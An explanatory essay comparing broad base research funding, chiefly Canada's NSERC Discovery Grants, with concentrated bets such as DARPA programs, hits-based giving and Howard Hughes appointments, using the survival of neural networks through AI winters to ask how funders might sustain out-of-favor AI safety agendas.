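# Broad Base Funding or Concentrated Bets: How to Keep Out-of-Favor Research Alive, from Neural Networks to AI Safety

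## The question and the terms it needs

Research funders can spread their money widely or concentrate most of it on a few recipients. Canada's national science council gives modest grants to most of the university scientists who apply, while other agencies give large grants to a small number of teams. The choice affects scientific output in general, and it matters especially for unfashionable research, because people working on an idea their field has dismissed have few other sources of money.

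Suppose a foundation has $30 million and wants a disfavored line of research to exist in fifteen years. It can pay forty researchers across the field $50,000 a year each, let them choose their own topics, and expect a few to work on the disfavored line. Or it can pay one laboratory committed to that line $2 million a year. The first option is a small example of *broad base funding*, which gives modest grants to a large share of qualified researchers, usually long and renewable, with little steering of topics. The second is a *concentrated bet*, a large or closely supported commitment to a few chosen people, groups or ideas. Most of the money in the first option goes to people who work on something else, while the second depends entirely on picking the right laboratory.

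Fifteen years is a realistic horizon because a *downturn*, meaning a fall of several years in the money or esteem available to a field, can last that long. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that combined attendance at artificial intelligence conferences peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. A student who entered the field at the peak would have been middle-aged by the recovery.

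### What survival requires

A *minority research agenda* is a line of research that most experts and funders in its field think is unlikely to succeed. They are probably right about most such agendas, but it is hard for a funder to tell the few exceptions from the rest at the time.

A research agenda survives only if somebody holds a job that permits the work. That person has to train students, or the agenda ends when they retire. Results have to appear in print, where later researchers and hiring committees can find them. Practical knowledge also has to pass from person to person, because papers leave a lot of it out. Neural networks, the computing method used as the main test case here, had trouble passing on practical knowledge. In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that research had slowed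 because people thought training a network took "arcane black magic", so they published a deliberately simple recipe.

These requirements can fail separately. After the AI bust of the late 1980s, Haigh found no sign that established AI professors left for other parts of computer science in large numbers, but grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for graduate students and postdocs. Yoshua Bengio, who stayed with neural networks, recalls in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* that negative attitudes in the mid-2000s made it difficult to publish and even to persuade graduate students to work in the area. So a field can keep its professors and look intact for a decade while it fails to train their replacements. The *minimum viable scale* of an agenda is the smallest number of people or amount of money with which it can still make progress and train successors, and a grant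 that leaves it below that level may only delay its end.

Keeping a research agenda alive is a different aim from making rapid progress, and a funder who confuses the two will probably fund the wrong thing. A few people who keep working and teaching can sustain an agenda through years when they publish little of note. Rapid progress may require expensive equipment or a large coordinated team. A former program manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, argues in CRA's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) that such a team can do work well beyond the scope of one professor's group.

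Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) has paid for the two aims separately. According to the *Report of the International Review Committee on the Discovery Grants Program* (2008), NSERC's ordinary Discovery Grant provided a stable base for a research program. Each year, 100 grant holders whose work showed exceptional promise of "rapid and significant progress" also received a supplement of C$40,000 a year for three years.

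Money alone may not speed up research. Bengio attributes the later success of neural networks partly to graphics processors, which made computing ten times faster, and partly to huge labeled data sets. A generous funder in 1998 probably could not have supplied either one, but could have kept researchers in the field until both existed.

### Four features that "broad" and "concentrated" run together

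Arguments for broad or concentrated funding are usually about four things at once: the number of recipients, the size of each grant, the length of the commitment, and who chooses.

It is easy to confuse how many applicants a funder supports with how much it gives them. The *success rate* is the share of applicants who receive any grant. The *funding rate* is the money awarded as a share of the money requested. By NSERC's figures, the success rate for Discovery Grants in 2007 was 70% and the funding rate was 38%. Most applicants, including successful ones, got much less than they had asked for, but critics who looked only at the success rate thought the program indiscriminate.

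A grant's length includes the prospect of renewal as well as the term printed on the award. A five-year grant that the holder can expect to renew supports a different kind of plan from one that cannot be renewed. Grants are usually chosen by a panel of other scientists or a single manager with a budget. A third option is *regranting*, in which a funder gives several individuals their own budgets to award grants independently. Regranting keeps the speed of individual judgment without making every grant depend on one person's taste.

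Two real arrangements show how these features combine. The Discovery Grant is long and small, and a panel awards it. Under the current rules in NSERC's *Discovery Grants program (individual)*, the grant typically runs for five years, and a researcher may hold only one at a time but may depart from the activities proposed in the application. The average grant in 2007 was about C$32,000 a year. NSERC does not intend it to cover the full cost of a research program, so it is a *base grant*, meaning a small grant that keeps a program going and that the holder can add to from other sources.

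A DARPA program is short and large, and one person designs it. The agency's managers "conceive, plan, and oversee" the work, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*, and they typically serve for less than five years. DARPA's *Our Research*, an archived page, reports about 100 managers and 250 active programs, each lasting three to five years on average. CRA puts the annual budget at roughly $3.5 billion, which works out to about $14 million per program per year. This estimate is crude because the budget and the program count come from different years and not all of the budget goes to programs. A program generally stops at its planned end, as the National Academies' *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) notes, although the agency may start others on the same problem.

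In this pair, the funder making the small grant is the patient one, though one might expect it to be the funder who spends heavily on a few things. A single chooser need not be impatient either. *Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, treats program directors' authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively as a key element of the DARPA model. But in the 1960s the same agency, then called ARPA, supported well-connected AI groups without formal competitive review or specific required deliverables, as Haigh describes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. A few officials awarded large sums and supervised their use loosely.

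The distinction affects how to interpret evidence. A finding that small grants yield more papers per dollar is evidence about grant size, but it is little help in deciding whether a panel or a manager should award the grants. Likewise, a famous success under one gifted manager may be due more to the length of the commitment than to the manager.

### AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funders and companies withdraw from artificial intelligence and researchers stop using the name. The term dates from the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which a big military program failed, startups collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Haigh tells the story in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The boom of the time rested on expert systems,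 programs that applied rules taken down from human specialists. Companies that bought them found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules; by 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff doing so. DARPA gave up its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh calls what followed a two-decade slump. Many accounts add an earlier winter from 1974 to 1980, but Haigh disputes it because membership of the main AI interest group in the Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. He allows that the few elite laboratories that depended on DARPA money may have suffered in those years, so whether there was a winter depends partly on whether one looks at those laboratories or at the whole field.

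Early AI was exposed to such shocks because it had few laboratories, few funders, and little to sell that might have attracted others. Having several funders gives little protection if they are *correlated funders*, meaning that their money or judgment tends to fail at the same time. Machine translation is an early example in Haigh's account. In 1966 a scientific panel sponsored jointly by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA issued a damning report on the subject, and American funding for it dried up. A researcher with grants from all three sponsors would have been little safer than a researcher with a grant from one.

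### Neural networks as a minority agenda

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights on the connections between many simple units. The idea is as old as AI and has fallen from favor more than once. It revived in the late 1980s and was very popular in the early 1990s, then lost ground again. Simard and colleagues recount that in 2000 the organizers of NIPS, the field's own conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while titles that mentioned certain rival methods did better. Training a network means searching for the weights that produce the fewest errors, and many researchers doubted the method because they believed the search would get stuck at a poor solution that no small adjustment could improve. Bengio and his colleagues later found that in large networks most of these sticking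 points are nearly as good as the best solution, but that result came after the method had succeeded. According to the Turing Award announcement quoted in Communications of the ACM, only a small group remained committed to neural networks by the early 2000s, including Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. Sandusky's *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) records that Hinton's work in Toronto received money from both NSERC and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton* says that the period ended in 2012, when Hinton and two students entered the ImageNet image recognition contest and almost halved the next-best error rate.

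Minority status and downturns are separate problems, as the history of neural networks shows. In the early 1980s, when AI was booming, the leading textbooks left neural networks out or dismissed them in a couple of sentences. The bust that followed discredited the rule-based approach that had crowded them out, and Haigh thinks this loss of faith made room for new ideas. A downturn can therefore improve a minority agenda's relative position even as total funding shrinks, but it is no guide to which minority agenda to back. In a chapter for a 1996 AI textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark presented three main approaches to the field: symbolic AI, neural networks, and artificial life, which included evolving programs and insect-like robots. Artificial life later faded as a unifying discipline, but a funder reading Clark in 1996 would have had little basis for choosing between it and neural networks.

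### What an AI safety agenda is

Technical AI safety is work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. An AI safety agenda is a line of such work with its own view of what the problem is and what would count as progress. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by the group Arb Research, lists dozens of agendas, which differ widely. Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to try to define notions such as agency and optimization precisely enough to help align a superintelligent system. Interpretability researchers study what a trained model's internal components compute. Others run large-scale experiments in which they attack models or retrain them on a narrow bad behavior to see whether it spreads. A theorist can work with little more than a salary, but the experimenters need computing power and access to strong models, so the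 minimum viable scale differs greatly between agendas.

The survey lists 10 outputs for agent foundations in 2025, 44 for sparse coding (one branch of interpretability) and 57 for assorted attacks on current models. By these counts, agent foundations looks most like a minority agenda of the three. The counts are rough, since the compilers spent about two hours on each entry and one reader reported that an entry listed works that did not exist. The compilers also say they miss most early-stage work that is hard to write up, which is where one would expect to find the least fashionable agendas.

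Funding for AI safety is growing fast as of December 2026, and the question is what a funder could set up now in case of a downturn. McDermott gave his warning at a conference held under similar conditions. According to Haigh, government money was flowing rapidly into AI at the time, and anyone with a few months of experience in the field could find well-paid work.

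## The case for a broad base: Canada's Discovery Grants

Canada's Discovery Grants are one large working example for a funder who wants a broad base in place before a downturn. NSERC has run the program under three successive names since the agency was created in 1978, and the international committee that reviewed it for NSERC in 2008 found its basic philosophy essentially unchanged over those thirty years. The program therefore provides a long record of how a broad base works, although most of that record comes from NSERC itself.

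### How a grant works

Applicants need an eligible position at a Canadian university. In the summer they send NSERC a notice of intent with a summary of the research and the names of five possible outside reviewers. In the autumn they send the full application, which includes a research proposal of up to five pages. A panel of Canadian and foreign scientists, called an evaluation group, rates the application on the researcher's record, the merit of the proposal, and the training the researcher has given and plans to give. Results arrive in April. A grant holder cannot apply again until the last year of the grant.

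Applicants must propose a program of research with goals that extend beyond the five years of funding. NSERC tells them that a single short project, or a collection of them, does not qualify. Grant holders can depart from their application to study any topic within the council's mandate, which is the natural sciences and engineering other than health. A project grant, by contrast, usually commits its holder to specific deliverables on a set schedule. A professor who became convinced of a disfavored method in the second year of a Discovery Grant could start working on it, and the panel would review the change only at renewal.

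Limiting each researcher to one Discovery Grant spreads the money, but it makes the program's success rate look more generous than it is when compared with other agencies' rates. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), about 24% of proposals won an award in the years after 2000, but about 40% of applicants won one, because scientists could submit several proposals and hold several grants.

The grant covers only direct costs, such as materials, travel, and stipends for students and technicians. The university pays the professor's salary and the overhead. In the United States, grants often pay part of the professor's salary, and universities commonly keep 30% to 40% of a grant for indirect costs. C$32,000 from NSERC therefore bought more research than the same sum from an American agency. In 2008, by NSERC's figures, a graduate student cost a grant holder up to C$22,000 in Canada, compared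 with C$40,000 to C$70,000 on an NSF grant, including tuition and overhead. The average Discovery Grant could thus pay for one student, with about C$10,000 left for everything else.

Grants this small work because universities already provide the first thing the research needs to survive, a job that permits it. A tenured professor who loses the grant loses students and supplies but still has a salary. A foundation that supports people outside universities would also have to pay their salaries, so it could not copy the program for anywhere near C$32,000 per person.

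### Where the money went in 2007-08

That year, NSERC spent C$328 million, or 36% of its total program spending, on Discovery Grants to some 10,300 researchers. In this period, the success rate was 70% and the funding rate was 38%.

The panels divided the money unequally. In the mid-2000s the largest tenth of grants accounted for nearly 21% of the funds and the smallest tenth for less than 5%. Applied to the 2007-08 budget, those shares come to roughly C$66,000 and C$15,000 a year per holder. The smaller sum would not have paid for one graduate student. The committee considered a minimum grant large enough to support a student but decided against a uniform minimum because costs and other funding sources differ so much between fields.

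Funding from other sources widened the gap. The top 1% of Discovery Grant holders had almost C$350,000 a year from all sources, about 3.5 times the average for all holders. For every dollar of Discovery Grant, they raised a dollar from other NSERC programs and nearly C$1.50 from outside the council. Half of all holders had C$55,000 or less in total. So Canada already concentrated much of its research money in 2007, mostly through programs other than Discovery Grants.

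The committee examined one way to concentrate the base as well. NSERC would have withdrawn the grants of the 2,100 established researchers in the bottom three tenths by grant size and given their C$38 million to the 2,850 researchers in the top three tenths, raising the top grants by 29%, or C$13,400 each. The committee thought this would do more harm than good, since the researchers who gained usually had other funding and many of those who lost their grants would have had to stop doing research and training students. Small universities would have suffered most, because 57% of the grants their faculty held were among the smallest 30%.

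Concentrating the grants would have been an even worse trade for minority research agendas. Cutting off 2,100 independent researchers would have given each of the others enough money to fund about three fifths of a graduate student. The committee could also cite NSERC data showing little difference in average paper quality between small and large grants, though that evidence has limits.

### What the holders value

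Grant holders who wrote to the committee praised the freedom to change direction and the dependable money for students. One, who had returned to Canada partly because of the program, wrote that good researchers know they can fund a few students and "pursue their basic research program come what may". Another argued for many small grants because young researchers are hard to assess, especially those with "the original ideas that are going to put people like us out of business". That argument is nearly the whole case for broad base funding of minority agendas, since established researchers who cannot tell which newcomers will overturn their field should avoid having to choose among them.

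A high success rate also saves time. A Discovery Grant holder normally writes one short proposal every five years. The NSF's experience in the early 2000s shows how much extra writing and reviewing a funder can create when demand grows faster than the number of awards. The NSF deliberately raised its average award from about $101,000 to $143,000, while the number of proposals grew by half. The success rate fell from 30% to 21% even though the budget grew by 44%, and the average number of failed proposals before each award rose from 1.7 to 2.2. The larger awards were only part of the cause.

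Discovery Grants also support training, which a research agenda needs to outlive its current professors. Almost 60% of the grant money went to students, postdocs and research staff. About 30,000 people received some pay from the grants, nearly three for each grant holder, and almost nine in ten of them were students. Because a doctorate takes several years, a five-year grant lets a professor take on a student with some confidence that the money will last until the student finishes.

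Finally, holders use the grant to win other funding. On average they raised a further 40% to 60% of its value from other NSERC programs, and the proportion tended to rise with the size of the grant. In pure mathematics, the Discovery Grant was often the only grant available. Discovery Grants could be enough on their own, as they were for the chemistry that won John Polanyi a Nobel Prize. He has said that the freedom they gave him was indispensable.

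This testimony comes mostly from grant holders. For the review, NSERC surveyed roughly 4,200 of them and only 260 applicants it had turned down. Polanyi's example also can't show how often small grants lead to work of that kind.

One weakness raised in the review itself is that some research is too expensive for a base grant. One respondent said that running an internationally competitive genetics laboratory costs at least C$200,000 a year, more than six times the average grant. The committee replied that such a laboratory should expect to draw on several sources. That is reasonable for a fashionable field but less so for one that other funders have dismissed, because a Discovery Grant alone could not sustain research that expensive.

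The other weakness is that, although the program spreads money across thousands of people, any one of them may depend on it for access to other funding. Most other Canadian programs in these fields informally required applicants to hold a Discovery Grant. Faculty who failed to get one after a try or two usually stopped applying, and the committee believed that they then found little research money anywhere else. Their potential funders were correlated, since one panel's refusal could cut a researcher off from the others.

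### Merit bins and the Accelerator Supplements

Before 2009, panels usually started from the applicant's previous grant and adjusted it slightly. In the 2007 competition, about 44% of renewals were within 10% of the previous amount. The committee thought this kept money with researchers whose work was declining and held back younger ones. It recommended that panels first rate each application on merit, without looking at the earlier grant or the budget requested, and sort the applications into "bins" ranging from those NSERC must fund to those it should not. Panels would discuss money only after this sorting.

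NSERC began using the new approach in 2009. Peter Nicholson, who had chaired the committee, said the changes would amount to "raising the bar", in remarks recorded in NSERC's *Discovery Grants competition results*. Funding immediately became somewhat more concentrated. The 2009 competition funded fewer researchers, with a higher average grant, according to Research Money's *Success rates down as NSERC announces results of overhauled DGP competition*.

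*Turning the spit* is an account by a scientist who joined an evaluation group for the 2014 competition. The panel spends the competition week rating applications and sorting them into bins by rating. At the end, each bin receives a grant level no higher than that of the bin above. The scientist stresses that the panel judges the application, not the applicant, so a distinguished scientist who writes a careless proposal can drop several bins.

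When the money runs out partway down a bin, a panel faces a small version of the choice between broad and concentrated funding. *NSERC responds*, a reply to critics published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), explains that NSERC had told its panels not to split a bin. Most panels in that competition chose to give smaller grants to more people, while the chemistry panel gave somewhat larger grants to fewer.

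The old habit of starting from the last grant probably protected people whose topics had gone out of fashion, because a panel that had lost interest in their work would still renew their grants at close to the old level. The committee did not weigh this benefit. It also wanted to abolish a guideline that capped cuts to above-average grants at 50%, though it accepted that panels should consider a phase-down of up to two years where students depended on the money. Merit bins reward improvement faster, but they leave researchers on unfashionable topics more exposed to cuts every five years.

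NSERC added a small amount of concentrated funding to its broad base through Discovery Accelerator Supplements, which went to exceptionally promising grant holders. Each supplement was worth C$40,000 a year, which more than doubled an average grant. About 300 people could hold one at any time, at a total cost of some C$12 million a year, less than 4% of the Discovery Grants budget. Researchers didn't fill in a separate form; the panels nominated a few people from the ordinary competition, looking for established programs with a bold idea or a recent breakthrough to exploit.

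The committee recommended using new money to double the number of supplements. NSERC eventually ended them instead. Its *Discovery Accelerator Supplements program* records that the council made the last new awards in 2021 and redirected the budget to its direct investments in discovery research and training. Recipients had reported that the money let them hire more people and try riskier work, so the closure does not show that the supplements failed.

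### The program today

NSERC's next large assessment, *Evaluation of Discovery Research (2020)*, covered 2013 to 2017. It reports about 10,000 grant holders at any time, an average success rate of 64% and average spending of C$369 million a year. The evaluators considered the program's basic logic sound and recommended that NSERC maintain it. Students and postdocs received 52% of the money. The closest comparable figure for 2006-07, which leaves out technicians and research associates, is 46%, so the program seems to have shifted toward training over the decade.

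The evaluators also found that early-career researchers with grants produced more than those without. This is weak evidence that the grants caused the difference, because the panels had picked the applicants they thought were stronger. The findings on equipment are more troubling for supporters of small grants. Only half of the funded researchers thought they had the equipment for cutting-edge work, and NSERC's separate equipment program could fund only one in five applications.

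NSERC (2025) gave the following results for that year's competition.

| Applicants | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average grant per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career researchers | 889 | 505 | 57% | C$38,110 |
| Established, first renewal | 472 | 328 | 69% | C$48,649 |
| Established, later renewal | 1,227 | 994 | 81% | C$51,559 |
| Established, no current grant | 787 | 298 | 38% | C$44,809 |
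| All | 3,375 | 2,125 | 63% | C$46,967 |

Success rates differ greatly between researchers who already hold a grant and those who don't. Researchers who have already renewed once keep their grants four times out of five, which gives them the continuity a long-lived agenda needs. Established researchers without a grant succeed less than half as often. Some of that gap must reflect the quality of the applications, but it also means that researchers who lose their funding have difficulty getting it back. NSERC helps new researchers with a one-time supplement of C$12,500 and the option of a sixth year. At small universities, applicants who deserved support but fell just below the cutoff can receive C$22,000 a year for two years if the university adds support of its own.

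The average grant has risen quickly since the 2023 competition, when it was C$41,706 (NSERC, 2023). The 2024 federal budget helped by adding C$47.4 million for core research grants in the 2025-26 fiscal year, according to NSERC's accounts. Between 2007-08 and 2025, though, the average grant rose by about 47%, roughly as much as Canadian consumer prices.

In 2026 NSERC awarded C$546.4 million to 2,312 researchers, according to its announcement *Minister Joly announces over $630 million federal investment in Canadian research*. That is about C$236,000 per researcher, which only makes sense as the value of the whole grant over five years, or about C$47,000 a year. The total therefore isn't comparable with the C$328 million of 2007-08. The average grant barely changed between 2025 and 2026, while the number of awards grew by 9%.

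NSERC's *2026-27 Departmental Plan* (2026) sets out a modest cut of 2%, or C$29.3 million a year, for three years from 2026-27, but does not say which programs it will affect. Other federal departments face cuts of 15%, according to CAUT's *Budget 2025 analysis*. The Canadian Association of Physicists' *Federal Budget 2025 backs AI & quantum, lays out the welcome mat* estimated that the research councils would keep most of the increase promised in 2024. Meanwhile, the government is putting new money into concentrated bets. NSERC's *Details on transfer payment programs* shows the council's spending on chairs for world-leading researchers rising from C$30 million in 2025-26 to C$77.5 million the next year, largely to recruit scientists from abroad. NSERC's next evaluation of its grants and scholarships is scheduled for 2026-27.

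### A grant for everyone

In *Ourselves to blame*, Richard Gordon, a radiology researcher, and Bryan Poulin, from a business faculty, urged NSERC to give every qualified researcher a baseline grant without peer review. They argued that the council, which funded 70% of applicants, was already leading the world toward uniform distribution and could readily go to 100%.

They had published a calculation in support, and the blog post *Why eliminate the peer-review of baseline grants?* (2009) reproduces its summary. They estimated that preparing one application and having reviewers reject it cost C$40,000, more than the average grant of C$30,000. So the government could drop the review and give everybody a grant for the same money. They thought quality would not suffer, because universities already select researchers when they hire and promote them, and journals review the results. In a comment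 under the post, Gordon added that baseline funding would allow long-range planning "independent of peer fads", which he took to be the purpose of tenure.

The physicist Sjoerd Roorda replied that they had overstated the cost of review relative to the grant by a factor of 26, and that the true cost was under 5% of the baseline grant. Roorda's figure is much more believable. Researchers apply once every five years, and a grant of C$30,000 a year pays out C$150,000 over that time, so even a C$40,000 application would cost only about a quarter of the grant. C$40,000 is also several months of a professor's pay, which is a lot for a five-page proposal, even counting the supporting documents and the reviewers' time. Five percent of C$150,000 is C$7,500, which seems about right.

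Most of the cost of peer review is professors' time, which universities pay for. Abolishing review would free a useful amount of that time, since NSERC thanked more than 7,300 outside reviewers in 2025 for work across its research and scholarship competitions. But it would not give NSERC cash to hand out. The council's entire administration budget in 2007-08 was C$44.7 million, so closing its offices altogether would have freed enough for about 1,500 grants of C$30,000.

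NSERC's reviewers noted that fewer than 70% of faculty in the eligible fields held a Discovery Grant. With 10,300 holders, that implies at least 14,700 faculty, including at least 4,400 without a grant. Paying 4,400 people C$30,000 each would have cost C$132 million a year, three times the administration budget.

The same figures undermine the two authors' second calculation, which divided the program's budget among 10,000 qualified people to get C$41,000 each. More than 10,000 people already held grants, averaging C$32,000, so including the rest could only have lowered the average. Splitting C$328 million among 14,700 people gives at most C$22,300 each, almost exactly the cost of one graduate student.

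Half of NSERC's C$912 million program budget would still have covered a baseline grant for everyone in 2007, giving 14,700 people C$31,000 each. Gordon explained in his comment that he and Poulin wanted about half of an agency's funds to go to baseline grants and the rest to ordinary competitions. But the extra C$128 million would have had to come from programs such as scholarships, research chairs and industry partnerships, so the proposal has to be judged against what those programs achieve.

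In 2017 Krist Vaesen and Joel Katzav made a similar calculation for the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, dividing each country's competitive government research funding equally among all its researchers. They concluded that the average researcher could keep the present number of doctoral students and postdocs and still have some money left for travel and equipment. This answers the objection that equal shares would be uselessly small, at least for research of average cost, though the C$200,000 genetics laboratory would still need another source of money. Like Gordon's calculation, theirs works because it draws on much more than the budget of a base grant program.

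A universal grant would help a minority research agenda because no panel could end a professor's funding at renewal. But it would help only people whom a university had already hired. Hiring committees are also made up of peers, and if they stop appointing people who work on an unpopular idea, a grant for every professor will support the existing researchers only until they retire.

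## The case for concentrated bets

When hiring committees stop appointing researchers who work on an unpopular idea, a funder can still pay their salaries, but it can afford only a few. Supporters of concentrated bets accept this limit because they expect a few projects to produce most of the value.

### Hits-based giving

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) made this argument for philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of two people who approved grants at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization, compared two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected benefit is equal, so a funder should be willing to make grants with a 90% chance of failure if the possible success is large enough. His historical examples of successes that could make up for a great many failed grants include the Rockefeller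 Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the early research behind the contraceptive pill.

Some of Karnofsky's conclusions would be hard for a review panel to accept. He argued that a funder should not insist on strong evidence, because good evidence is expensive and tends to exist only for ideas that others have already funded. The funder should know what experts think without deferring to them, although he would consider it a bad sign if none agreed. Only a few people should make the decision, since a compromise among many is likely to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. In his ideal case, which is close to a grant for a minority research agenda, a trusted staff member with deep knowledge of a subject wants to support someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate.

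There was little evidence for this approach. Karnofsky picked his examples because they had succeeded, and he admitted that he did not know enough about the funders behind past successes to say much with confidence. Eight months later, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) was still offering $1,500 to have the question studied.

Unequal returns alone also don't justify large grants. Suppose a funder has $10 million and can make either 100 grants of $100,000 or ten grants of $1 million. If each small grant has a 1% chance of a great success, the funder can expect one. The ten large grants do as well only if each has a 10% chance. A budget B divided into grants of size s yields (B/s) × p(s) expected successes, where p(s) is the chance that a grant of that size succeeds. Larger grants are therefore better only where p(s) grows proportionally faster than s. That can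 happen if projects achieve almost nothing below a certain size, or if a funder who makes ten grants chooses much better than one who makes a hundred.

### Research that small grants cannot buy

Critics thought Discovery Grants were too small for some research. In August 2007, as NSERC began the review that led to its merit bins, vice-president Isabelle Blain said people had asked for years whether the council was "spreading the peanut butter too thinly". Research Money's *NSERC launches reviews to determine whether Discovery Grants Program and peer review* (2007) reports that she also wondered whether Canada could support world-class scientists at these funding levels. She presented both as open questions.

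Suppose a dismissed research agenda needs a laboratory costing at least $1 million a year to survive, and only one funder will support it. With $2 million, that funder can sustain two such laboratories, but if it gives twenty people $100,000 each, none of them will have enough to run one.

A funder can sometimes reach the necessary scale by concentrating its spending on a shared facility, and still serve a broad base of researchers. Around 1980, Robert Kahn of DARPA wanted university researchers to be able to design and test their own computer chips, as researchers in industry could. DARPA paid for a shared service called MOSIS, which manufactured chips for any qualified applicant. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, counts this kind of infrastructure among the agency's clearest successes of the period.

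### What a chosen group can do together

Members of a small group can meet often and share methods that never appear in papers. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported such a group of neural network researchers. Belonging to a group also reassures researchers that others take their work seriously, which matters when journal editors and graduate students do not.

DARPA's speech recognition program also benefited from a common test. From 1988 Charles Wayne managed fourteen projects at eleven institutions. He gave them a standard library of spoken sounds, and at annual meetings each team ran its system on samples that DARPA supplied. By the fall of 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary with 94% accuracy, at close to the speed of speech and without adapting to the speaker. Roland and Shiman consider the standard library Wayne's most important contribution.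 Forty professors with separate base grants could have agreed on a common test, but none of them would have had the job of organizing it.

Close groups can also share mistakes. Karnofsky lived with people who shared his interests, and he accepted that relying on friends for advice could create an echo chamber. He thought excluding them would make the organization miss some of its best opportunities, so he proposed disclosing the relationships and actively looking for the best counterarguments. Good counterarguments are harder to find for a minority agenda, because many of the outsiders who could correct the group have stopped following its work.

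### Backing an idea that a committee would reject

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. Within four years he had strong results, and the reviewers of his next application wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) uses the story to show how review panels can discourage exploration. The story is also a good argument for flexible grants, because Capecchi did the work with money awarded for other projects.

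DARPA's approach, often called the ARPA model, lets one program manager decide, so there is no need to ignore the panel. The manager picks a technical problem, works out which parts need solving, calls for proposals, and chooses several teams to work on those parts. The manager can then move money between teams as results come in. In February 1988, for example, DARPA called for proposals for computers that would divide a task among many processors, with the eventual goal of a trillion operations per second. It had received 42 responses by June.

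Stephen Squires, who managed this work, developed a system for increasing his bets in stages. A good idea could easily get a small budget, and a project got more money as its technology worked at larger scales, until companies or the military could take it over. A manager using this system places many small bets at first and concentrates the money later, when there is more evidence. The Institute for Progress's *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) reports that Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, thinks the managers' control over funds is a large part of why the model works.

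An unpopular idea has a better chance of being funded when individual managers decide, because only one of them has to like it. Suppose one expert in ten likes an idea, and experts form their opinions independently. A panel of five that decides by majority will approve the idea less than 1% of the time, while a single manager drawn from the same experts will approve it 10% of the time. The manager will also approve more bad ideas than the panel.

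The disadvantage is that the next manager may not agree. Jack Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989, cut its funding for AI. His successor, Barry Boehm, had also been skeptical of AI but restored the money after leading researchers visited and convinced him that the field's survival depended on it. According to Roland and Shiman, Squires later lost command of the office for "playing favorites" and responding poorly to other people's visions. A minority agenda can do well under a sympathetic manager, but it needs another source of money for when that manager leaves.

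### The Howard Hughes study

The best evidence for backing a few people generously comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organization that spent almost $700 million a year on biomedical research and science education at the time of the study. Universities nominate scientists, a jury picks a few of them, and Hughes supports them in their existing posts. An appointment then typically lasted five years, and Hughes usually renewed it at least once. Investigators could change topics freely, and those who lost their appointment kept some funding for two more years. The standard NIH grant, by contrast, paid for a specified project for three to five years and averaged $225,000 a year in direct costs in 2007. NIH was much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

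Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were small, so their winners still had to rely on other grants, especially from NIH. Hughes chooses people who are already doing unusually well, so a simple comparison would have overstated the benefit of its funding. To address this, they estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from their highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, career age and type of laboratory. They dropped 49 scientists who had no reasonable counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled Hughes investigators. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the scientists, such as in ability.

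By this estimate, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. It raised the number among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 97%. Hughes investigators also had more failures. They published 35% more papers that were cited less, relative to other papers of the same year, than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect this pattern from people taking greater risks.

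Their topics also changed. The keywords on their papers were newer and overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited the papers. NIH reviewers scored their grant applications worse than the prizewinners'. The reviewers may have disliked unusual research, although Azoulay and colleagues note that scientists with secure funding may also put less effort into proposals.

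The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that reviewed its bets after three years would have seen almost no benefit.

A Hughes appointment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much these results support concentration. Investigators got more money, a longer commitment, freedom to change direction, a lenient first review, and advice from eminent scientists. The jury may also have recognized people who were about to do their best work, which their past publications would not fully show. Azoulay and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the program's tolerance of failure and its long horizon. They could not isolate the effect of the money, and they note that Hughes investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers.

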